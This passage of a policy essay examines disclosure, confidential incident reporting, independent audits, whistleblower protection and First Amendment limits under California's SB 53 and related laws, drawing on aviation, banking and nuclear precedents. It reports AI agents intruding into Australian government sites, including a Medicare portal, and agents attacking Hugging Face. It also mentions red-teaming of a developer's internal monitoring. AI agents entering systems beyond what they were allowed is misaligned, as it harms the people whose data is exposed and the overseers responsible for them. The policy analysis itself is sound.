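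Australia's experience shows how delay can harm a victim. According to IBTimes UK's account of the complaint, OpenAI's models gained access in June 2026 to non-public data on Australian government websites, including a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The state of California says OpenAI and others identified intrusions of this kind only after the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI could not have told Australia about the breach before mid-July. Until then, Australian officials could not close the gap the models had used or warn people whose records might have been exposed.

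No law on frontier AI would have required OpenAI to warn Australia. Under the European rules, the report would have gone to the European Commission, and under SB 53, if the breach had qualified at all, to California's Office of Emergency Services. Neither law gives a foreign victim a right to be told. Australia's privacy law requires an organisation that holds personal data to notify people of a serious breach, but here that organisation was the government agency, which had not noticed the intrusion and so could not report it.

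The Australian breach seems to have come to light because Hugging Face caught the agents a few weeks after it happened. OpenAI then began a wider review of its models' activity, and says it notified the organisations it found were affected. It has not, as far as is known, been fined in Europe for failing to report the earlier incidents, and it has received no legal credit for disclosing them. The complaint against OpenAI in California now includes the intrusions the company identified in that review.

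## Public release, confidential reporting and independent checks

California is using OpenAI's disclosures against it in court, which gives every developer a reason to disclose less. One remedy is to let developers report to officials in confidence. Pilots, banks and nuclear power companies give safety information to organizations that keep part of it secret, and they probably report more as a result. But secrecy can also protect officials who fail to act on a report.

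The arguments favour publishing developers' commitments and the main results of their tests, and sending technical details and reports of new incidents to officials first. Someone independent needs to check both what developers publish and what they send to officials. Of the three states with disclosure laws, only Illinois has made such checks compulsory. American free-speech law may limit how much any state can make a developer say.

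### What confidentiality gains and what it costs

Suppose developers have 100 near misses a year. They would report 80 if only officials saw the reports, but 30 if the public saw them too, because publicity brings lawsuits and drives away customers. If officials act on half of confidential reports and 90% of public ones, they deal with 40 near misses under confidential reporting and 27 under public release. If they acted on only 30% of confidential reports, they would deal with 24, fewer than under public release.

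Write r for the share of incidents that developers report and a for the share of reports that officials act on. Confidential reporting deals with more incidents when

r(confidential) × a(confidential) > r(public) × a(public).

With these figures, officials would need to act on more than about 34% of private reports. Nobody has measured any of the four quantities for AI developers. In the Chinese pollution experiment, publicity made officials much more likely to act. The formula also leaves out people who could use a report to protect themselves, such as a hospital that learns of a flaw in its software.

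### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974, an airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but not those of other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over the scheme in 1976. Its analysts read each report, telephone the sender if they need more detail, and then remove names and other identifying facts. They publish many of the anonymised reports in a searchable database and send warnings about urgent hazards to the FAA and the industry.

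The FAA may not use a report to punish the sender unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. A pilot who inadvertently broke a rule and reported it within ten days can also avoid a fine or suspension if the FAA has found no other violation in the past five years. The FAA may still record the violation.

NASA now receives about 100,000 confidential aviation safety reports a year, so the promise of confidentiality seems to encourage reporting. Nobody knows how many accidents the reports have prevented. Air travel has become much safer since the scheme began in 1976, but aircraft, radar and training have also improved, and every airline operates under the scheme, so there is no comparison group.

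The aviation scheme publishes what happened without identifying who made the mistake. California's rules for AI incidents make public only anonymised and aggregated information. Removing names protects pilots because there are hundreds of thousands of them, but it would do little to protect one of five developers. Anyone who read that about 700 agents had attacked a software company would know which developer was involved. California could therefore keep developers anonymous only by leaving out most of the details that others could learn from.

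The immunity is also limited. Applied to AI, it would cover a developer that promptly reported a near miss, but not one that caused serious harm, knowingly broke its rules or concealed the event.

### Bank ratings and stress tests

American bank examiners rate each bank from 1 (the soundest) to 5, and federal rules prohibit the bank from revealing its rating. Edward Simpson Prescott, then an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, defended this secrecy in 2008. Examiners get much of their information from the bank itself, and the bank would have more reason to give them misleading information if it expected them to publish it. Publishing the ratings could therefore make them less accurate for both officials and the public.

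Itay Goldstein and Yaron Leitner (2018) give another reason for secrecy. In their model, publishing the results of stress tests, which estimate how much a bank would lose in a severe recession, can prevent banks from sharing risk with one another.

For example, suppose a bank survives only if it can sell its assets for at least 10. Three banks' assets are worth 6, 11 and 16, but only the regulator knows which is which. If the regulator says nothing, investors pay the average of 11 for each, and all three survive. If it publishes the figures, the weakest bank fails. In a bad year, the assets are worth 3, 9 and 15. The average is 9, so all three fail if the regulator says nothing. If it identifies only the weakest, the other two sell for 12 and survive. If it publishes every figure, only the strongest survives. Goldstein and Leitner conclude that a regulator may do best to publish nothing in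 good times and some information, though not always all of it, in bad times.

This argument gives little support to hiding AI test results. A weak bank becomes safer if investors mistake it for an average one, because their money keeps it open, but a similar mistake about a dangerous AI model does not make the model safer. A closer parallel is an unrepaired software flaw, where publication can itself cause the harm.

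The Federal Reserve has published stress-test results for individual large banks since 2009, while keeping examiners' ratings secret. Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino (2014) found that banks with larger capital shortfalls in the first results had worse share-price reactions, so investors seem to have learned something from the results. Publication did not set off a run on the banks. Banks also could not withhold their data, because the Federal Reserve can demand it. Prescott's argument is therefore weaker for facts that officials can demand and check than for what a manager tells an examiner in conversation.

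### Peer review at nuclear plants

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. About every two years, the institute inspects each plant with a team that includes engineers from other companies. It rates the plant and shares the rating with the other companies' chief executives, but not with the public. The industry's insurer also considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

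*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's study of the institute, explains that the companies cooperated because a serious accident at one plant could have closed every plant. Emergency automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven a year at a typical reactor in 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules in those years, so the decline cannot be attributed to the institute alone.

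Private criticism did not always work. The institute had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the Commission shut it down in March 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then wrote to the company's directors, and the company's two most senior executives left. Peer review had more effect after the regulator closed the plant.

A campaign group sued to obtain the institute's reports from the Commission, which held copies. In 1992, a federal appeals court let the Commission withhold them because the institute had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally release such material. The institute had warned that plant staff would be less candid if the public could read what they said.

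Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies, and an accident at one could bring strict rules for all. But most power companies in the 1980s had local monopolies, so they lost little by revealing weaknesses to one another, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also kept its own inspectors at every plant, and no government does this at AI companies.

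### When secrecy protects officials

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after a run on its deposits. The Federal Reserve's review found that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers, and that examiners had not pressed it hard enough to fix its problems. The findings were secret, so depositors and shareholders could not have complained about this. Publishing the findings might have forced the bank to act, but might also have brought on the run earlier.

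California's Office of Emergency Services could also ignore a serious incident report from an AI developer. Outsiders would probably not find out, because the state exempts these reports from its public-records law.

A state could reduce this risk without publishing each report immediately. It could send every report to two agencies, as Illinois does, so that one can notice if the other does nothing. It could also publish how many reports it received and what it did about each. It could then release the reports after a fixed period unless an official gave a written reason for delay.

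In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) write that a government body receiving information needs the security to protect it, the expertise to understand it, the authority and resources to act on it, and independence. They suggest that a single body doesn't need to receive everything. For example, a biosecurity agency might be the best reader of a report about pathogens.

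### Who should receive which information

Kolt and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, propose that developers report details of how they train and use their models to governments only. Information about risks, incidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers, but a developer would receive it only if it contributed its own. Sharing of this kind would have helped before the 1974 air crash, when United's warning did not reach other airlines. The scheme largely leaves out the general public, who would bear most of the harm.

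Together with the arguments of the earlier sections, these proposals point to the following division.

| Kind of information | For the public | For officials and auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | What the model can do, in general terms | The prompts and tools that achieved it |
| Test results | Which tests the developer ran, how many trials, how many successes | Full records, so that someone can repeat the test |
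| Safeguards | The developer's commitments in full; how often safeguards fail | How filters and monitors work, and their known weaknesses |
| Incidents | An account of each, once the developer has repaired the flaw | A full report within days |
| Models in internal use | A short summary, with a delay if necessary | What the model can do, its tasks, its independence and who monitors it |

For capabilities, a public summary with a full confidential version is best, because possible victims can use a warning without seeing the prompts that an attacker or a rival would want. The same arrangement is best for test results, but with more of the figures public. Requiring developers to list every test they ran would also stop them from hiding a bad result by appearing not to have tested.

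Developers should publish their safety promises in full so that rivals and campaigners can check whether they keep them, as the Midas Project did when it accused OpenAI of breaking its own. They should keep the design of a filter confidential for as long as knowing it would help someone get past it.

There is a strong case for reporting incidents confidentially at first, because the flaw may still be unfixed and the developer may not yet understand what happened. But there is little reason to keep incidents secret permanently, since other developers and possible victims need an account they can learn from. Anyone whose systems the model entered needs a direct warning well before the public account appears.

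### Models that developers use before release

A model in internal use can do damage before any transparency report is due. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes disclosures about such models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. For instance, developers would report how long a model works without human direction, and what share of the changes to the system that trains new models is reviewed by a human expert.

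The public would get broad summaries, while regulators or trusted outsiders would get the sensitive details. The share of a developer's computing power that goes to internal models would sometimes stay private, because news of a sudden increase could lead rivals to speed up their own automated research. Other facts would become public after a short delay. Benchmark scores would be due with each major update of an internal model or every 90 days, whichever came sooner.

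Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR, who had private access, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Publishing a description of those systems would probably have been a slower and riskier way to find the vulnerabilities.

Charnock and colleagues argue less convincingly that revealing worrying uses is ultimately in a developer's interest, because the developer can then fix problems before they grow. This holds only if the developer would bear most of the consequences of an accident. Without a legal duty to adopt their scheme, developers with the most worrying practices would have the least reason to do so.

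### Formats that allow comparison

Two developers can run the same test and report figures that can't be compared. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a simulated hospital system on each attempt. If a developer allows ten attempts and requires only one success for a pass, the chance of a pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. One developer could truthfully publish 5% and another 40% for equally dangerous models.

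A standard format would make each developer state the number of attempts, the time allowed, the tools the model had, whether its safeguards were on, and how hard the testers tried to get a dangerous result. California, New York and Illinois prescribe topics to cover but not a format like this. It would also make omissions easier to notice, since an empty box stands out more than a missing paragraph in a 200-page system card.

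A format that named particular tests would soon be out of date, and developers could train their models to pass those tests. Charnock and colleagues recommend two public benchmarks for research skills, but note that the best models may already be close to the maximum scores, and the results would reveal little once they get there. It would be safer to specify how developers report a test and let an agency revise the list of tests. New York's new office has some power to make such rules.

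### Redactions that nobody outside can judge

SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls this exemption a safety valve because it weakens a developer's claim that the state is taking its property by making it publish a secret. He concedes that the exemption may also undercut transparency.

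A reader cannot tell whether a redacted paragraph would help an attacker or embarrass the developer. The developer's description of what it removed may be too vague to settle this, and the unredacted text it keeps on file helps only if someone asks to see it.

An auditor who sees the full text, as auditors in Illinois will, could check each redaction and say publicly whether the developer's reason was sound. A time limit on redactions would also help, since the details of a flaw stop being dangerous once everyone affected has fixed it.

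### The missing check in SB 53

In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group quotes *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the law drew on, as saying that transparency is not enough without independent verification.

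SB 53 deliberately left out the yearly outside audits that, according to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 1047 would have required. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, said in February 2026 that audits might return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

The auditors that Illinois requires will check whether a developer follows its own framework. This makes the developer's promises more credible but no stronger, so a developer that promised only to "consider" testing for biological risks could pass easily.

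California has passed laws to regulate AI auditors, but so far it does not require anyone to hire one. Governor Newsom signed the two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, only registered auditors may check an AI company's compliance with state law from 2029. They may not review their own earlier work or have a financial interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their judgment. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the company within the past year. Auditors can apply for a higher, voluntary status as "independent verification organizations".

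The incentive to hire one of these organisations comes from lawsuits. If someone sues over harm from a model, the company's audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. This could encourage serious audits, or cheap ones bought for use in court.

Newsom went further after the attack on Hugging Face. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) describes his order of 18 September, which asked experts to consider placing verifiers in developers' offices to check frameworks and transparency reports. Two months later, the experts recommended that the state set minimum standards and require independent testing during training, development and use, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). They also recommended wider incident reporting. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan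 to stop rogue AI* points out that none of this is law yet and urges the legislature to adopt it.

Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI itself wants SB 53 to require monitoring for serious incidents while a model is still in training or testing. That would cover an event like the Hugging Face attack, but monitoring by the developer is not an independent check.

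### The Carnegie report on putting the law into practice

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment published on 10 November, examines how California should implement SB 53. It starts from the problem that a legislature that acts early may lock in bad rules, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. Singer and colleagues see SB 53 as a way to produce the evidence that later laws will need.

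On this view, a disclosure duty can be worth having even if no developer changes its behaviour immediately. But the evidence has to be good enough to learn from, which depends largely on the state's early choices, such as how detailed frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports. According to the report, California also needs more capacity to evaluate models and must ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

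Under SB 53, the Attorney General can investigate and sue, but no official is responsible for routinely checking developers' claims. Singer and colleagues write that the approach "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims", which somewhat overstates what SB 53 provides.

The pool of experts is small, as the report's list of contributors shows. Since working on the report, one author has joined the California emergency office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Rules that bar people from auditing their recent employers are sensible, but they will leave few qualified auditors to choose from.

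### Who pays the auditor

An auditor that depends on a developer for work has a reason to be lenient. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1405, who said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." The article also gives the example of credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crash, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted.

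Having so few frontier developers makes an auditor more dependent on each client. An auditor with 200 equal clients loses 0.5% of its income if one leaves, while an auditor whose only clients are the five frontier developers, paying equal fees, loses 20%. Illinois forbids fees that depend on the audit's result, but a developer can still hire a different auditor the following year.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it can matter who pays an auditor. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were often above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements.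 Auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment does not show how much central payment would achieve by itself.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists proposes a similar fund for AI, financed by companies and governments. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. Collecting money from five developers would be easy, but repeating the auditors' work would be harder than in Gujarat, where a second person could measure the same chimney. Many judgments about an AI company's safety practices have no single correct answer.

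A compulsory audit can also become a formality. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law. If auditors published their methods and results, as Siegel-Singh suggests, other evaluators could expose a superficial audit.

### Employees who know what the report left out

Employees see what happens every day, while an auditor visits only occasionally. In the previous section's example, a developer gained by disclosing an incident only if the chance of discovery was above 20%. Suppose 50 employees know about an incident and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, so the developer gains by disclosing. If only five employees would be willing to report, each still with a 1% chance of doing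 so, the chance falls to about 5% and the developer stays silent.

How many people the law protects therefore matters a great deal. SB 53's main protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage safety risks, so it could leave out an engineer who comes across an incident by accident. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. Employees who qualify can sue an employer that retaliates (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026).

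Wider whistleblower protection would lead to some mistaken reports and could expose trade secrets. Letting employees report confidentially to an official who can check claims before acting would limit both problems. Employees would probably also be more willing to do this than to talk to a journalist.

### How far a state can compel a company to speak

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts laws that make people or companies say things. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three standards that courts apply to such laws. The two that are easier for a law to meet are named after Supreme Court cases and apply only to commercial speech.

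| Standard | What the law must satisfy | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling public interest, and a law narrowly tailored to it | The law rarely survives |
| *Central Hudson* | A substantial interest that the law directly advances, without going further than necessary | The law may survive |
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial information, reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | The law mostly survives |

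Whether a disclosure law survives in court often depends on whether it demands facts or opinions. On 9 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled on two Californian climate laws. National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026) reports that the court let the state require companies to publish emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It found that the state probably could not require emissions figures for their suppliers and customers, or reports on the financial risks climate change poses to them. It held that the risk reports demanded subjective, forward-looking judgments on a politically contested issue. According to Mayer Brown's *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling* (2026), the court applied intermediate scrutiny to the requirements it allowed and strict scrutiny to those it blocked. The ruling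 is preliminary, and either side can appeal.

No court is known to have applied this reasoning to SB 53, but some parts of the law look easier to defend than others. A statement that a model succeeded in 12 of 40 trials is a fact about the developer's own product, much like a company's figure for its own emissions. An assessment of whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe is closer to a climate-risk report. California could reply that SB 53 does not make developers adopt the state's opinions, because each developer sets its own thresholds and describes its own methods. In an earlier case about social media, the Ninth Circuit suggested that a state could require companies to publish policies they already had.

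Making the reports confidential might not solve the problem. In 2024, the same court blocked a California law that required online businesses to assess risks to children, even though those assessments were for the Attorney General and not the public.

The first direct test for AI is xAI's case against AB 2013, California's training-data law. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He found that the required summaries probably counted as commercial speech because they help people choose between models, according to the extracts in Reason's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). But he applied the *Central Hudson* standard instead of the one that is easier for the government to meet, and wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" later.

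xAI also argued that the law took its trade secrets without compensation. Bernal found this claim too general, because the company had not shown how its datasets differed from its competitors', according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*.

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November, and the judges appeared sceptical of the company's arguments (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). They had not published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). xAI's broadest argument is that the *Zauderer* standard should cover only disclosures that prevent deceptive advertising or accompany an offer to sell something. If the court accepted this argument, SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and many older disclosure rules in finance, health and environmental protection would become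 harder to defend.
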